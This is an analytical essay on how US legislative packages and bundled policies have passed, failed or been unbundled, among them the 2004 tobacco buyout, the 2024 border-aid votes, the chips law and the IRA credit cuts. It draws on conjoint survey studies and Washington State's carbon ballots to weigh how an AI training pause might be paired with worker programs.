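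Congress later passed separate laws on parts of the subject. It paid tobacco farmers to give up their production quotas in 2004, and gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes in 2009, when Democrats held large majorities. The 2009 law was narrower than McCain's bill, but its passage doesn't show that a narrow bill would have passed in 1998, because Congress was also friendlier in 2009.

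Advocates of a pause could easily repeat the sponsors' error. A senator who says that a pause "would need to do something for workers" has not promised to vote for one that does. The sponsors might have avoided this error by adding the tax cut only after enough Republicans had publicly committed to ending debate.

### The border and foreign aid package

In the winter of 2023–24, Senate Republicans said they would support more aid to Ukraine only if it came with stricter border policies. Senators from both parties negotiated those policies for months, but most Republicans then rejected the result. The episode is unusually informative because the Senate voted on nearly every combination of the two parts.

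| Date | Proposal | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Democrats' aid package, without the border changes Republicans wanted | 49–51 |
| February 7, 2024 | Aid and the negotiated border deal | 49–50 |
| February 13, 2024 | Aid without the border deal | 70–29 |
| April 23, 2024 | Aid, with the TikTok measure and others | 79–18 |
| May 23, 2024 | The border deal alone | 43–50 |

The first two totals leave out the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, who supported both packages but voted no so that he could bring them up again. Each package therefore had 50 supporters, ten short of the number it needed. Senate Press Gallery's *Wednesday, February 7, 2024* (2024) lists the senators who crossed party lines on the second vote. The border deal attracted four Republicans but drove away four members of the Democratic side who had voted for the aid in December. Bernie Sanders also voted no, but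 he had already opposed the aid because it set no conditions on military help for Israel. So g and l were both 4, and months of negotiation left the total unchanged.

Six days later the aid alone got 70 votes. Compared with that vote, the border deal had lost the aid 20 supporters, but compared with the December vote it had lost none. The aid had hardly changed in those two months, but its value of Y had risen by 20.

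The failed package may have caused some of that rise. In December a Republican could justify voting against the aid by saying Democrats would not deal with the border. That position was harder to hold after Democrats accepted a deal and Republicans rejected it. Ukraine was also running short of ammunition, which made the aid more urgent. Nobody can separate the two effects, but the episode suggests a vote on a package can change how legislators later vote on its parts.

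Many Republicans said they rejected the deal because its border rules were too weak. NHPR's *Senate advances military aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan* (2024) reported that others said openly that they wanted to keep the border as an issue for the 2024 campaign. Donald Trump, who was leading the race for the Republican nomination, also opposed the deal. Stricter border rules could not have won over senators who wanted the problem to remain unsolved.

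Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the House in April. Republican leaders offered conservatives a separate border bill to make the foreign aid easier to accept. Conservatives called it a "show vote" because leaders used a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, according to *U.S. House votes down border bill favored by conservatives* (Office of Rep. Don Davis, 2024). The bill fell short of that, with 215 votes to 199, and the Ukraine aid passed the same day by 311 to 112.

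By May the border deal was no longer bundled with other measures, yet it did worse than before, with only one Republican voting to advance it. According to Axios' *Bipartisan border deal fails again in Senate* (2024), two of the three senators who had negotiated the deal voted no, and one of them, Kyrsten Sinema, called the vote a political game. Narrowing the deal didn't help, because Democrats had scheduled the vote largely to put Republicans on record.

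The border deal failed both with and without the aid, while the aid passed on its own. A pause joined to popular spending could fail in the same way, so it would help its supporters to know whether the spending would pass on its own.

### Immigration bills, broad and narrow

Congress has also tried both broad and narrow immigration bills. The comprehensive bills of 2006, 2007 and 2013 combined tighter enforcement with new work visas and a path to legal status for millions of people living in the country illegally. The DREAM Act covered only people who had arrived as children and went on to college or the military. This part of reform had the most public sympathy, but it never became law, which suggests that narrowness alone does not make a bill easy to pass.

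In June 2007 most senators voted against ending debate on a comprehensive immigration bill. That October the Senate tried the DREAM Act by itself, and it got more votes than the comprehensive bill had, but still fewer than the 60 it needed. The comprehensive bill had probably been hurt by a labor-backed amendment, adopted by a single vote, that ended its guest-worker program after five years. Many business groups and some Republicans had wanted that program from the deal. But the bill also faced furious opposition to what critics called amnesty, which no change to the visa program would have removed.

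In 2010 the DREAM Act passed the House, and a majority of senators again voted to advance it without reaching 60. On the day of that Senate vote, the Senate also voted to repeal the ban on openly gay service members, after leaders had pulled the repeal out of a stalled defense bill and offered it separately. Separation helped the repeal because it already had 60 supporters, but it did nothing for the DREAM Act.

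Three years later, a comprehensive bill won the votes of more than two thirds of senators, a larger share than the DREAM Act ever had. Shortly before the vote, two Republican senators, Bob Corker and John Hoeven, helped the bill by securing an amendment that would have roughly doubled the number of Border Patrol agents, and several Republicans then supported the bill. The Senate's membership had changed since 2010, so the comparison isn't clean, but the broad bill was no harder to pass there.

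The House never voted on it. Republican leaders objected to its size and said they preferred a series of smaller bills, but they did not bring a smaller bill granting legal status to a vote either. Most House Republicans opposed legal status itself, whatever else the bill contained. Legislators find it easier to complain that a bill is too big than to say they oppose its purpose, so advocates who trim the bill in response may then face objections to what is left.

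### The chips law

The 2022 law that subsidized American computer chip factories began as part of a much larger bill about competing with China. The Senate passed that bill in 2021 with support from both parties. The House added provisions on trade, labor and climate in its own version, which it passed in early 2022 with almost no Republican votes. More than 100 members from many committees then met to reconcile the two versions, but each committee had its own provisions to defend, and the members had not finished by the summer.

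Then McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, announced that his party would block the competition bill if Democrats pursued a separate bill on energy and drug prices. Cutting provisions could not directly answer his objection, which had nothing to do with the competition bill's contents, but his threat gave Democrats a reason to drop the disputed parts and move quickly. Leaders reduced the bill to the chip subsidies and a tax credit for building factories, and it comfortably cleared 60 votes in a procedural vote in July. Only afterward did they add back a large authorization of money for scientific research, which had its own supporters in both parties. The wider bill passed the Senate with about as many votes as the smaller one had received.

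House Republicans had another reason to object to the chips bill. Hours after the Senate passed it, Democrats announced an agreement on the energy and drug bill, and Republican leaders responded by urging their members to vote against the chips bill. About two dozen voted for it anyway. The text had not changed since the Senate vote, so the lost votes were a reaction to the other bill.

Of the additions in the larger bills, the House's trade and climate provisions probably did harm, because they marked the bill as a Democratic one and gave negotiators more disputes to settle. The research money did no visible harm in the Senate vote. Leaders could tell which additions did harm because they had first tested support for the core and knew how many votes they could lose.

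Supporters of a pause could also hold a procedural vote on the pause alone before choosing what to add. The chips subsidies had well over 60 votes when leaders tested support this way. If a pause got 45, its supporters would learn how many more votes they needed, but wavering senators would also see that they could safely withhold their support.

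## How the pause can be dropped while the program survives

A package can get 60 Senate votes and still fail to deliver a pause. Senators who voted for the package to get the program have no further reason to support the pause once the program is secure. This is a commitment problem, in which one side gains by making a promise and gains again by breaking it after the other side has delivered.

Negotiators can cut the pause from the bill before the final vote or weaken it until it binds nobody. Leaders can also pass the program first, in a separate bill, and never pass the pause. If the pause is enacted, a later Congress can repeal it or a president can decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. The program is usually safer, because people notice when a monthly payment stops and know whom to blame. People don't see the disaster that a working pause prevents, and the companies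 it restrains have a reason to fight it every year.

### The tobacco buyout of 2004

From the 1930s the federal government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, which kept prices high. These rights to sell, called quotas, became valuable. By 2004 about 416,000 people owned quotas, and most of them rented theirs to the roughly 57,000 people who still grew tobacco. Quotas for the two main types of tobacco had shrunk by more than half since 1997, and owners wanted the government to end the system and compensate them. Public health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes, but the Supreme Court had ruled that the FDA would need new powers from Congress to do so.

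According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*, people on both sides came to see joining the buyout with tobacco regulation as a political necessity. On July 15, 2004, the Senate voted 78 to 15 to add both to a corporate tax bill. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a tobacco state, was not keen on regulation, but Fox News quoted him as saying that the two issues "needed to be married" for either to get out of the Senate. The House had passed its own version of the tax bill a month earlier.

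| | House version, June | Senate version, July | Final law, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to quota owners and growers | $9.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Tobacco companies | Tobacco companies |
| Years of payments | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| FDA regulation of tobacco | No | Yes | No |

The final text needed a majority of each chamber's negotiators in the conference committee. California Healthline's *House Conferees Reject Provision in Corporate Tax Bill* reported that on October 5 the senators voted 15 to 8 to keep the regulation and the House members voted 8 to 3 against it. The next day the committee considered an amendment that would have restored the regulation, added $2 billion for growers and paid them over seven years instead of ten. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2004) complained that four members from tobacco states, including McConnell,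 voted against the amendment.

Another of the four, Senator Jim Bunning of Kentucky, told the Senate that he had voted for regulation in July "only as a means to get my growers a buyout" (Congressional Record, 2004), and he now called a buyout without it the best of both worlds. He added that the House would not pass a bill containing the regulation, so the $2 billion may never have been a real offer. But the House had shown that it would pay growers without regulation. Distrust kept the program's supporters loyal to the package in the three-bloc chamber, but they had little reason for it here.

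Senators Mike DeWine and Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the regulation, threatened to block the final bill. Their position was weak because the bill cut taxes for manufacturers and ended export subsidies that had led the European Union to put tariffs on American goods. Bill Frist, the majority leader, predicted that senators would not kill it "over something that isn't in it". The House passed it by 280 to 141 and the Senate by 69 to 17 (California Healthline's *Senate Approves Corporate Tax Bill Without FDA Tobacco Regulation Provision*). Senator Christopher Dodd, who voted no, protested in the Congressional Record (2004) that the bill broke an agreement to combine help for growers with protection for children.

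Attaching the regulation to a bill that most members wanted had helped it pass the Senate. But once negotiators removed it, the regulation's supporters could not punish the growers without also punishing manufacturers and exporters. An AI pause attached to the defense bill would carry the same risk. If negotiators kept the jobs program and dropped the pause, the pause's supporters could retaliate only by voting against the whole military budget.

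Pink Sheet's *FDA tobacco regulation burns out* reports that the Senate passed the regulation as a separate bill on October 10, by unanimous consent. Senators gave up nothing by passing it, since the House had no need to take it up and did not. The House passed a similar bill in 2008, but the Bush administration opposed it. In June 2009 the Senate voted 79 to 17 and the House 307 to 97 for the law that gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco (FDA Law Blog's *Congress Passes The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009)). President Obama signed it four years and eight months after President Bush signed the buyout.

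### Infrastructure first, the rest later

In 2021 Democratic leaders tried to keep two bills together by controlling when Congress voted on them. One funded roads, water systems and broadband and had Republican support. The other, Build Back Better, contained most of President Biden's plans for social programs and climate, and Democrats meant to pass it through reconciliation without Republican votes. Progressives feared that moderates would lose interest in the larger bill once the infrastructure bill passed.

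In June, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi promised not to take up the infrastructure bill until the Senate had passed the larger one. Biden backed the plan, which put pressure on Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia who had doubts about the cost (The Week's *Biden backs Pelosi plan to hold infrastructure deal*). Biden also said he would not sign one bill without the other. Two days later, after Republicans who had negotiated the infrastructure deal objected, he said he had not meant to threaten a veto (PBS (2021)).

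The link lasted until November 5, when the House passed the infrastructure bill by 228 to 206. Thirteen Republicans voted for it and six Democrats voted against it (Roll Call, *House sends infrastructure bill to Biden without budget vote*, 2021). Eleven more Democratic defections would have stopped it. Most progressives instead accepted a written pledge from moderate House members to vote for Build Back Better by the week of November 15 if the official cost estimates matched the White House's figures (quoted in WBEZ, 2021).

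The House passed Build Back Better two weeks later. But Democrats needed all 50 of their senators, and the pledge did not bind Manchin, who announced in December that he would vote no. The people who made the pledge could therefore keep it without the bill becoming law. The infrastructure bill was already law by then, so progressives had nothing left to withhold. Nobody can tell whether holding it back longer would have worked, since Manchin's objections to the cost of the larger bill might have defeated both.

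Manchin agreed to a smaller version in the summer of 2022, and it became the Inflation Reduction Act. It kept most of the climate spending and left out the child care, preschool and expanded child benefits. An earlier draft of the bill would have paid electric utilities that added clean power quickly and fined those that did not. Democrats dropped that plan in October 2021 because Manchin opposed it, but kept the tax credits for clean energy. One of the few restrictions to survive was a charge on methane leaking from oil and gas operations.

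### The 2025 cuts to the climate credits

Many supporters expected the money in the Inflation Reduction Act to protect the law after Democrats lost power. *Clean Investment Monitor* (Bermel, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calculated that companies invested $289 billion in building clean energy projects and factories between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, and that 77 percent of it went to districts that Republicans represented in 2025. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might vote against a full repeal, when the party could lose only a few votes and still pass one. In February 2025 an energy consultant told Semafor that most of the credits would be safe because Republican districts benefited from them.

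In March, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chair of the tax committee asking to keep the credits, and 14 of them repeated the request in May. A week later the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill that ended or phased out most of the credits. One switched vote would have defeated it, but 13 of the 14 voted yes, and the other, who supported the bill, missed the vote (Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*). The final version passed in July by 218 to 214, with two Republicans opposed (Axios' *House passes Trump's "big, beautiful bill" after stamping out GOP rebellion* (2025)). One of them, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, was the only one of Mihan and Fankhauser's 32 to vote no. His district had no clean energy investment in their data, and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he objected to changes in Medicaid, the health program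 for people with low incomes.

The cuts were part of a package too. Representative Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven clean energy projects and 4,462 related jobs, voted yes because the bill contained the rest of Trump's domestic program. Mihan and Fankhauser had warned that party leaders might force such votes. A positive program can therefore lose its protection the same way a pause can, when opponents put its repeal in a bill its defenders want for other reasons.

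The 2025 law cut energy credits deeply but did not end them all. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* estimates that it will save about $499 billion on the credits over ten years, roughly 60 percent of what full repeal would have saved. Ending three credits for electric vehicles accounts for about $190 billion of the gross savings, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wind and solar projects lost most of their future credits. Support for existing nuclear plants survived almost intact, and some companies that capture carbon dioxide will receive more than before. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) reports that the credit for making solar, wind and battery parts will cost about half as much as it would have without the law.

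Restrictions did worse than benefits. Semafor noted in February that Republican leaders were already attacking the methane charge while leaving the tax credits alone. Congress soon overturned the rule for collecting the charge, and the July law postponed the charge until 2034. The same law left fuel economy standards in place but cut the fines for carmakers that miss them to zero.

This last change points to a weakness in any pause that relies on fines. Repealing a pause outright would probably take 60 votes in the Senate, because the Byrd rule would keep the repeal out of reconciliation, while cutting a spending program takes only a simple majority. But fines bring in revenue, so a simple majority could probably reduce them to zero through reconciliation. Prison terms, like those in the Sanders–Casar bill, would be harder to remove this way, but a president who opposed the pause could still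 choose not to prosecute.

### Clauses that tie the parts together

Drafters can make a program harder to separate from a pause in several ways. The simplest is to start both on the same day, so that nobody collects the benefits before the restriction applies. This fails if an administration can postpone one of them. The Affordable Care Act's insurance subsidies and its requirement that large employers offer coverage were both due to begin in January 2014, but the Obama administration postponed the employer requirement and the subsidies started on time.

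A trigger makes one part of the bundle depend on an event, such as regulators confirming that every large data center has stopped training stronger models. How well it works depends on who decides whether the event has happened. In 2000 Congress allowed pharmacists and wholesalers to import cheaper medicines if the health secretary certified that it was safe and would save money. No secretary did so for two decades. If a pause began only after an official certified some danger, an official who opposed the pause could delay it as long. It would be safer to begin the pause automatically and require a certification to end it.

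A trigger can also end the program if the pause ends. Workers and towns that receive the money would then have a reason to defend the pause. But a later Congress can delete a trigger as easily as any other provision. The Inflation Reduction Act would have kept its credits for clean electricity until the power sector met a target for cutting emissions, or until 2032 if that came later. The 2025 law removed the target and set fixed end dates. In the three-bloc chamber, the 65 members who prefer the program alone could likewise repeal the pause and the trigger in one bill.

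When judges strike down part of a law, they usually leave the rest in force, so a successful lawsuit by an AI company could end the pause and leave the program running. An inseverability clause tells judges to void the whole law if they void a named part. This gives the program's beneficiaries a reason to help defend the pause in court. It also lets people who oppose both parts bring down the whole law by defeating only the weaker one. Senators rejected such a clause during the 2001 debate on campaign finance reform, and many of the bill's supporters saw it as a way to bring down the whole law. The Supreme Court later struck down several parts, but the ban on unlimited donations to national parties survived. An inseverability clause doesn't protect against repeal or a president who won't enforce the law.

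Congress can instead withhold the money until the restriction takes effect. In 1984 it passed a law that would withhold part of a state's highway funds, starting in fiscal year 1987, if the state still let people under 21 buy alcohol. By 1988 every state had complied. The law worked because the states that wanted the money also controlled the restriction. Electricians waiting for work on public buildings cannot make OpenAI stop training, so withholding their wages would punish them for something they do not control. They could lobby for the pause, but they could also lobby Congress to release the money without it, which is an easier request to grant. Withholding is better suited to programs that pay states to halt data center construction or companies to stop training.

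Holding back money also makes the offer less attractive to the people whose votes it is meant to win. The tobacco buyout instead let growers and quota owners sign their ten years of payments over to a bank for a smaller immediate lump sum, which made the benefit hard for a later Congress to take away. A bank would pay much less for income that stopped whenever lawmakers ended an AI pause. Supporters have to trade off payments that recipients trust against payments that give recipients a continuing stake in the pause, though they could offer some of each.

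Conditions in contracts are sometimes harder to drop than conditions in statutes. After the cigarette companies settled with the states in 1998, they agreed to pay growers $5.15 billion over 12 years. When Congress made the companies fund the buyout in 2004, the agreement's terms ended the remaining payments, about $2.6 billion, without a further vote. The payments would have continued under the House version, which used taxpayers' money. An AI package could pay chipmakers or cloud companies through contracts that required them to return the money if they supplied a prohibited training run. The government would still have to enforce the contracts, but a company that had already spent the money would be more reluctant to break them.

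### Benefits first, restrictions later

Some climate researchers think governments should deliberately pass the benefits first. Meckling and colleagues (2015), in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy*, argue that subsidies for clean energy build a group of companies, investors and workers who then support a carbon price. Pahle and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, add that early policies can remove other obstacles to stricter ones. For example, subsidies make solar panels cheaper, so a later limit on emissions costs less. Their examples are Germany, which guaranteed prices for renewable power 14 years before the European carbon market opened in 2005, and California, which set a renewable energy target 11 years before its cap on emissions took effect.

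Sequencing avoids the commitment problem because it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise. A solar company supports a carbon price because it makes coal power more expensive. Most positive programs in an AI package would not give people a similar stake in a pause. Workers with guaranteed income support have no more reason to want a pause than before, and perhaps less, because losing a job to AI would hurt them less. The closest parallel to the solar industry is companies that test AI systems for safety or monitor chips, since strict rules would bring them business. Public money could help them grow, but they would attract far fewer votes than a jobs program.

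The tobacco regulation passed easily once the growers had their money, but paying them first was probably not the main reason. Senators had already backed the regulation by a wide margin in 2004. The obstacles were the House leadership and then the president, and elections removed both. The buyout may still have helped, since Bunning cited an economist's estimate that 70 to 75 percent of growers would leave the business after it, which would have left fewer people to fight the regulation.

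The Inflation Reduction Act is a harder test of the theory, because it did put benefits first. Less than three years later, the clean energy industry could not save most of its subsidies, let alone win a carbon price. The industry is now shrinking, so more time may not strengthen it. E2, a group that campaigns for clean energy, reports that clean energy jobs fell by nearly 37,000 in 2025, after four years of growth.

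Delay also gives opponents time to cancel a restriction before it begins. The Affordable Care Act included a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it, while the law's subsidies continued.

People who want a pause because they expect dangerous systems within a few years have a more basic objection, which is that the pause could come too late. If Congress passed a jobs program in January 2027 and the pause followed after the same gap as tobacco regulation, the pause would begin in September 2031. The two-year pause in Bayesian Investor's scenario would have ended more than a year and a half earlier. Waiting would also strengthen the pause's opponents. Germany's solar industry wanted climate policy and grew over time, but in the United States the AI companies would be the ones growing,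 with more customers, more debt and more reason to resist a halt.

A faster sequence could begin with measures a pause would need anyway, such as chip tracking, trained inspectors and a license for the largest training runs. Some of these would win support from people who oppose a pause but worry about China, and having the measures in place would let a later Congress impose a pause in months instead of years. But AI companies would see from each measure that a pause might follow, and Congress could still decide not to impose one.

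## What survey experiments and ballot votes show about packages

Legislators are more likely to vote for a package if they expect their constituents to like it. Researchers have tested in surveys whether people prefer a restriction with benefits attached, and voters in several states have voted on real restrictions. The experiments come mostly from climate policy, which, like an AI pause, asks people to give something up now to reduce a danger that many of them doubt or consider distant.

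### How a conjoint experiment isolates one provision

If 55 percent of people like a package, that figure doesn't show which part they like. A conjoint experiment solves this by generating hypothetical proposals with each feature chosen at random. Respondents usually see two proposals side by side and choose one.

Suppose 1,000 people each judge four pairs of proposals, 8,000 proposals in all, and the computer puts a jobs program in a random half of them. On average, the proposals with the program are then no cheaper or stricter than the rest. If people choose 56 percent of the proposals with the program and 44 percent of those without it, the program raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points. Researchers call this figure the average marginal component effect, and it is averaged over all the combinations of other features that the computer could have drawn.

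In a forced choice, respondents must pick one proposal even if they would vote against both, so the 56 percent figure does not measure how many would prefer the proposal to no new law. Some researchers therefore also ask respondents to rate each proposal separately.

The figure also mixes how many people like a provision with how much they care about it. Suppose the proposals differ only in whether they include a jobs program and whether an AI pause lasts one year or three. Forty percent of respondents care most about the program and always choose the proposal that has it. The other 60 percent care most about the length, but when the lengths are equal they would rather do without the program. The first group chooses 75 percent of the proposals with the program, and the second group chooses 37.5 percent. Proposals with the program win 52.5 percent of the time and those without it win 47.5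 percent, so the program appears to add 5 points, although 60 percent of people would vote to remove it from any given package. The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik described this problem in 2022.

### Two climate studies that seem to disagree

In the summer of 2019, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed 2,476 Americans, using two conjoint experiments to test 40 climate, social and economic measures. They published the results in 2020. Bergquist's 2019 slides, *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change*, describe the design of one experiment. Each package could include some type of carbon tax, a social policy and an economic policy. It also had a total budget, a monthly cost of $10 to $55, and either Democratic or bipartisan sponsors.

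Economic measures (a job guarantee, unionized clean energy jobs and retraining for fossil fuel workers) raised support for a climate package by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Common Dreams (2020). Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* gives a range of 6 to 14 points for the three. Social measures, such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage, added 11 points on average.

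The three economic measures raised support more among Democrats, but none lowered it among Republicans. Government-run health insurance and free college did lower Republican support, but they still raised support overall because Democrats liked them more than Republicans disliked them. According to the abstract Auburn University circulated for a talk by Bergquist, the economic and social measures were especially effective at winning support from people of color. Bipartisan sponsors also increased support, mostly among Republicans.

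*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a later study, found no such gains. In August and September 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 2,521 US adults to five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone: a carbon tax returned to taxpayers in monthly checks, research funding, tax breaks for clean energy, and a requirement for 80 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030. Each of the other groups rated the same four policies paired with one type of addition.

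Respondents answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The table shows the average change across all respondents, adjusted for ideology and demographics. It also shows unadjusted averages for respondents who called themselves liberal or very liberal, and for those who called themselves conservative or very conservative.

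| Climate policies paired with | Change in overall support | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Roads, bridges and rail | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| A halt to new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Only the last two changes in overall support are statistically significant. A drop of 0.08 is equivalent to about a quarter of respondents moving one step down the scale. Marshall and colleagues report their main results by ideology, but a check using party instead gave consistent results.

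The halt to new regulations was supposed to attract conservatives, and such a clause had appeared in a real bipartisan bill. Adding it lowered support for the climate policies by about 0.12 among liberals and did not raise it among conservatives. Even people who called themselves somewhat conservative rated the combination 0.07 lower than the climate policies alone. The social justice measures, such as reserving a quarter of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities, lowered support among conservatives without significantly raising it among liberals. In both cases people reacted more strongly to the part they disliked, which psychologists call negativity bias.

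### Why the results differ

Chance alone probably does not explain the gap. The redistribution result has a standard error of 0.02, so a gain of more than about 0.04 would fit the data poorly. An analysis that counted only whether people supported or opposed each policy gave similar results, and a 12-point gain would probably have shown up there.

The two studies tested different additions, though. The 2021 study's redistribution group saw one of four measures, chosen at random: a tax increase on households earning over $400,000, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, or unionized clean energy jobs. Only the jobs measure closely matches one of the 2019 study's economic measures, and averaging the four could hide a gain from jobs behind losses from taxes. The 2021 study also didn't test a job guarantee, retraining, housing or a minimum wage, which were the 2019 study's most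 reliable additions.

The 2021 study also compared additions against a policy on its own, whereas in the 2019 experiment a package with no social policy usually still had an economic one. If the computer drew every option equally often, only one package in 20 had neither. The 12 points therefore mostly measure what a jobs program adds to a package that already contains other things. Someone deciding whether to turn a bare restriction into a package needs the 2021 study's comparison.

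The 2019 respondents also knew each package's cost and sponsor. When respondents know the cost, adding a jobs program does not make the package look more expensive. The 2021 respondents saw neither, so they may have guessed that a longer list meant higher taxes or a more partisan bill. The samples also differed. The 2021 study recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and did not let respondents call themselves moderate.

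The researchers see less conflict between the studies than the headlines suggest. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* reports that the redistribution results followed a pattern similar to the 2019 study's but were too small to be statistically significant. Matt Burgess, a co-author of the 2021 study, adds that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, so economic help appeals to more people than either of the additions that lost support.

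For an AI pause, the 2021 design is closer to the advocate's question because it compares a restriction alone with the same restriction plus one addition. The 2019 design is better for choosing among programs. Together, the studies suggest that adding help with jobs would do little to reduce public support for a pause and might increase it, mainly among Democrats. Adding a concession that people recognize as the other side's agenda is riskier. One example is deregulation offered to win conservatives, and an AI bill that paired a pause with preemption of state laws could meet a similar reaction.

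Direct questions about packages have produced mixed answers, and people who reject bundling in general may still support a particular package. In 2019, 68 percent preferred addressing climate change together with social and economic issues, and 18 percent preferred addressing it alone. In May 2020, during the coronavirus recession, the same three researchers ran another conjoint experiment, this time on relief packages. Adding wind and solar investment raised support by 8.5 points and clean transportation by 6.1, while investment in electricity transmission made no difference. Yet when asked directly, 58 percent of the same respondents wanted Congress to focus on coronavirus relief alone (Equitable Growth's *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages*). The researchers think people took the direct question to mean that climate spending would take money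 from relief.

### Pairing costs with compensation

European researchers have focused on packages that combine measures people resent with measures they want. Michael Wicki, Lukas Fesenfeld and Thomas Bernauer, for example, ran choice experiments on transport policy in China, Germany and the United States. Fesenfeld cites the results as evidence that measures people see as beneficial can make up for costly ones.

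Fesenfeld (2022), in *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, tested whether combining measures changes how people judge them. The 9,115 respondents, in Germany and the United States, considered ways to reduce either meat eating or driving. Everyone first compared single-measure proposals. A random subset of about 3,000 then compared packages of four measures, with each measure set by computer to no change, a moderate level or a strict level. The table shows how the strict version of each measure changed a package's chance of being chosen.

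| Strict version of the measure | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on meat or fossil fuels | −8.9 points | −18.2 points |
| Public money for low-emission alternatives | +14.1 points | +7.8 points |
| Standards for meat or car producers | +9.4 points | +4.5 points |
| Limits on consumers, such as car-free days in city centers | −5 to −7 points | −5 to −7 points |

If the effects simply add up, combining a high tax with generous subsidies produces a net gain of about 5 points in Germany but a net loss of about 10 points in the United States. Adding strict producer standards to the U.S. package reduces the loss to about 6 points.

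People thought packages would do more for the climate than single measures but would also restrict their own lives more. A package's complexity sometimes drew attention to its costly parts. Fesenfeld had expected this, reasoning that people who cannot weigh every part of a long proposal look for one telling item, and a tax stands out. But complexity did not reverse people's basic preferences, and mixing wanted and unwanted measures could still raise support.

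Strict standards for companies gained support in both countries, while limits on what people could eat or drive lost it. An AI pause would be closer to the company standards, because it would restrict a few companies and people could keep using the models they have. If the public sees it that way, a pause may need little compensation to be popular, but it would need more if opponents persuaded people that it threatened their savings or jobs.

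A package's name can reduce support as much as its contents raise it. In early 2021, McConnell surveyed 1,203 people in rural parts of eleven western states about a bundled climate policy (*'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, 2022). Calling it "the Green New Deal" lowered support by 9.1 points, and adding information about the local effects of climate change did not restore that support. Fewer than 1 percent of the people sampled responded, so the 9.1-point figure may not hold for the rural West as a whole, but random assignment makes the comparison between the two wordings sound.

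In December 2018, before most people had heard of the Green New Deal, 57 percent of conservative Republicans supported it, according to earlier research that McConnell cites. By April 2019 a majority of registered voters had heard of it, and Republican support had fallen sharply. An early poll that describes an AI package neutrally could be just as misleading, because voters would not yet know which party the package belonged to.

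### Washington State's three votes on carbon

Washington State comes closest to an experiment with real ballots because it has voted on versions of the same restriction with different benefits attached. Its voters decided whether to introduce a carbon price in 2016 and again in 2018. The legislature passed a cap on emissions without a referendum in 2021, and voters decided whether to repeal it in 2024.

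| Year | Question on the ballot | Where the money went | Vote for the carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adopt a carbon tax | Tax cuts and credits | 41% |
| 2018 | Adopt a carbon fee | Clean energy, forests, affected communities | 43% |
| 2024 | Repeal the existing cap | Transit, clean energy and other programs | 62% (voting to keep it) |

The 2016 measure was designed to be revenue-neutral. It would have taxed carbon dioxide at $25 a ton by its second year and raised the rate slowly after that. In return, the state would have cut its sales tax by one percentage point, reduced a tax on manufacturers and sent money to low-income working families. Its sponsors hoped conservatives would accept a tax that did not enlarge the government. Instead, the measure divided the left. The state's largest labor federation and several groups representing communities of color opposed it, partly because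 it spent nothing on clean energy jobs or on the places that pollution harms most.

The 2018 campaign tried to fix this. Labor, environmental and tribal organizations helped write a fee that started at $15 a ton and spent the revenue on clean energy, forests, water and affected communities. The coalition was much broader, but the opposition was also much better funded. Oil companies paid for most of the opposition campaign, which cost about $31 million, roughly twice what supporters raised. The fee got only about 3 points more than the tax had, even though 2018 was a much better year for Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell won reelection on the same ballot with 58 percent, so probably at least a quarter of her voters rejected the fee.

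The economists Soren Anderson and Ioana Marinescu and the political scientist Boris Shor compared the two results by precinct. Conservative precincts preferred the revenue-neutral tax, and liberal precincts preferred the fee with spending. The new package gained some voters and lost others, and total support changed little. Ideology explained about 90 percent of the differences among precincts, so the design of either measure could not have mattered much.

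The 2024 result looks like a clear win for packages. By then the cap had been in force for almost two years, and companies had paid the state more than $2 billion for the right to emit. The money helped fund buses, free transit for young people, electric school buses and many other things, and some households had just received $200 off their electricity bills. Opponents blamed the law for higher gasoline prices. The share voting to keep the law was about 5 points higher than Kamala Harris's share of the state's presidential vote, so some of Donald Trump's voters must have supported it.

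But the benefits are only one explanation. In all three elections most voters chose to leave the law as it was, and people who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no. The spending advantage had also shifted, with the law's defenders outspending the repeal campaign. Voters did narrowly approve a measure protecting access to natural gas that year, so they were not rejecting everything. They also voted by 64 to 36 percent to keep a tax on large capital gains. That margin suggests that the programs helped, since the tax pays for schools and child care and has nothing to do with climate.

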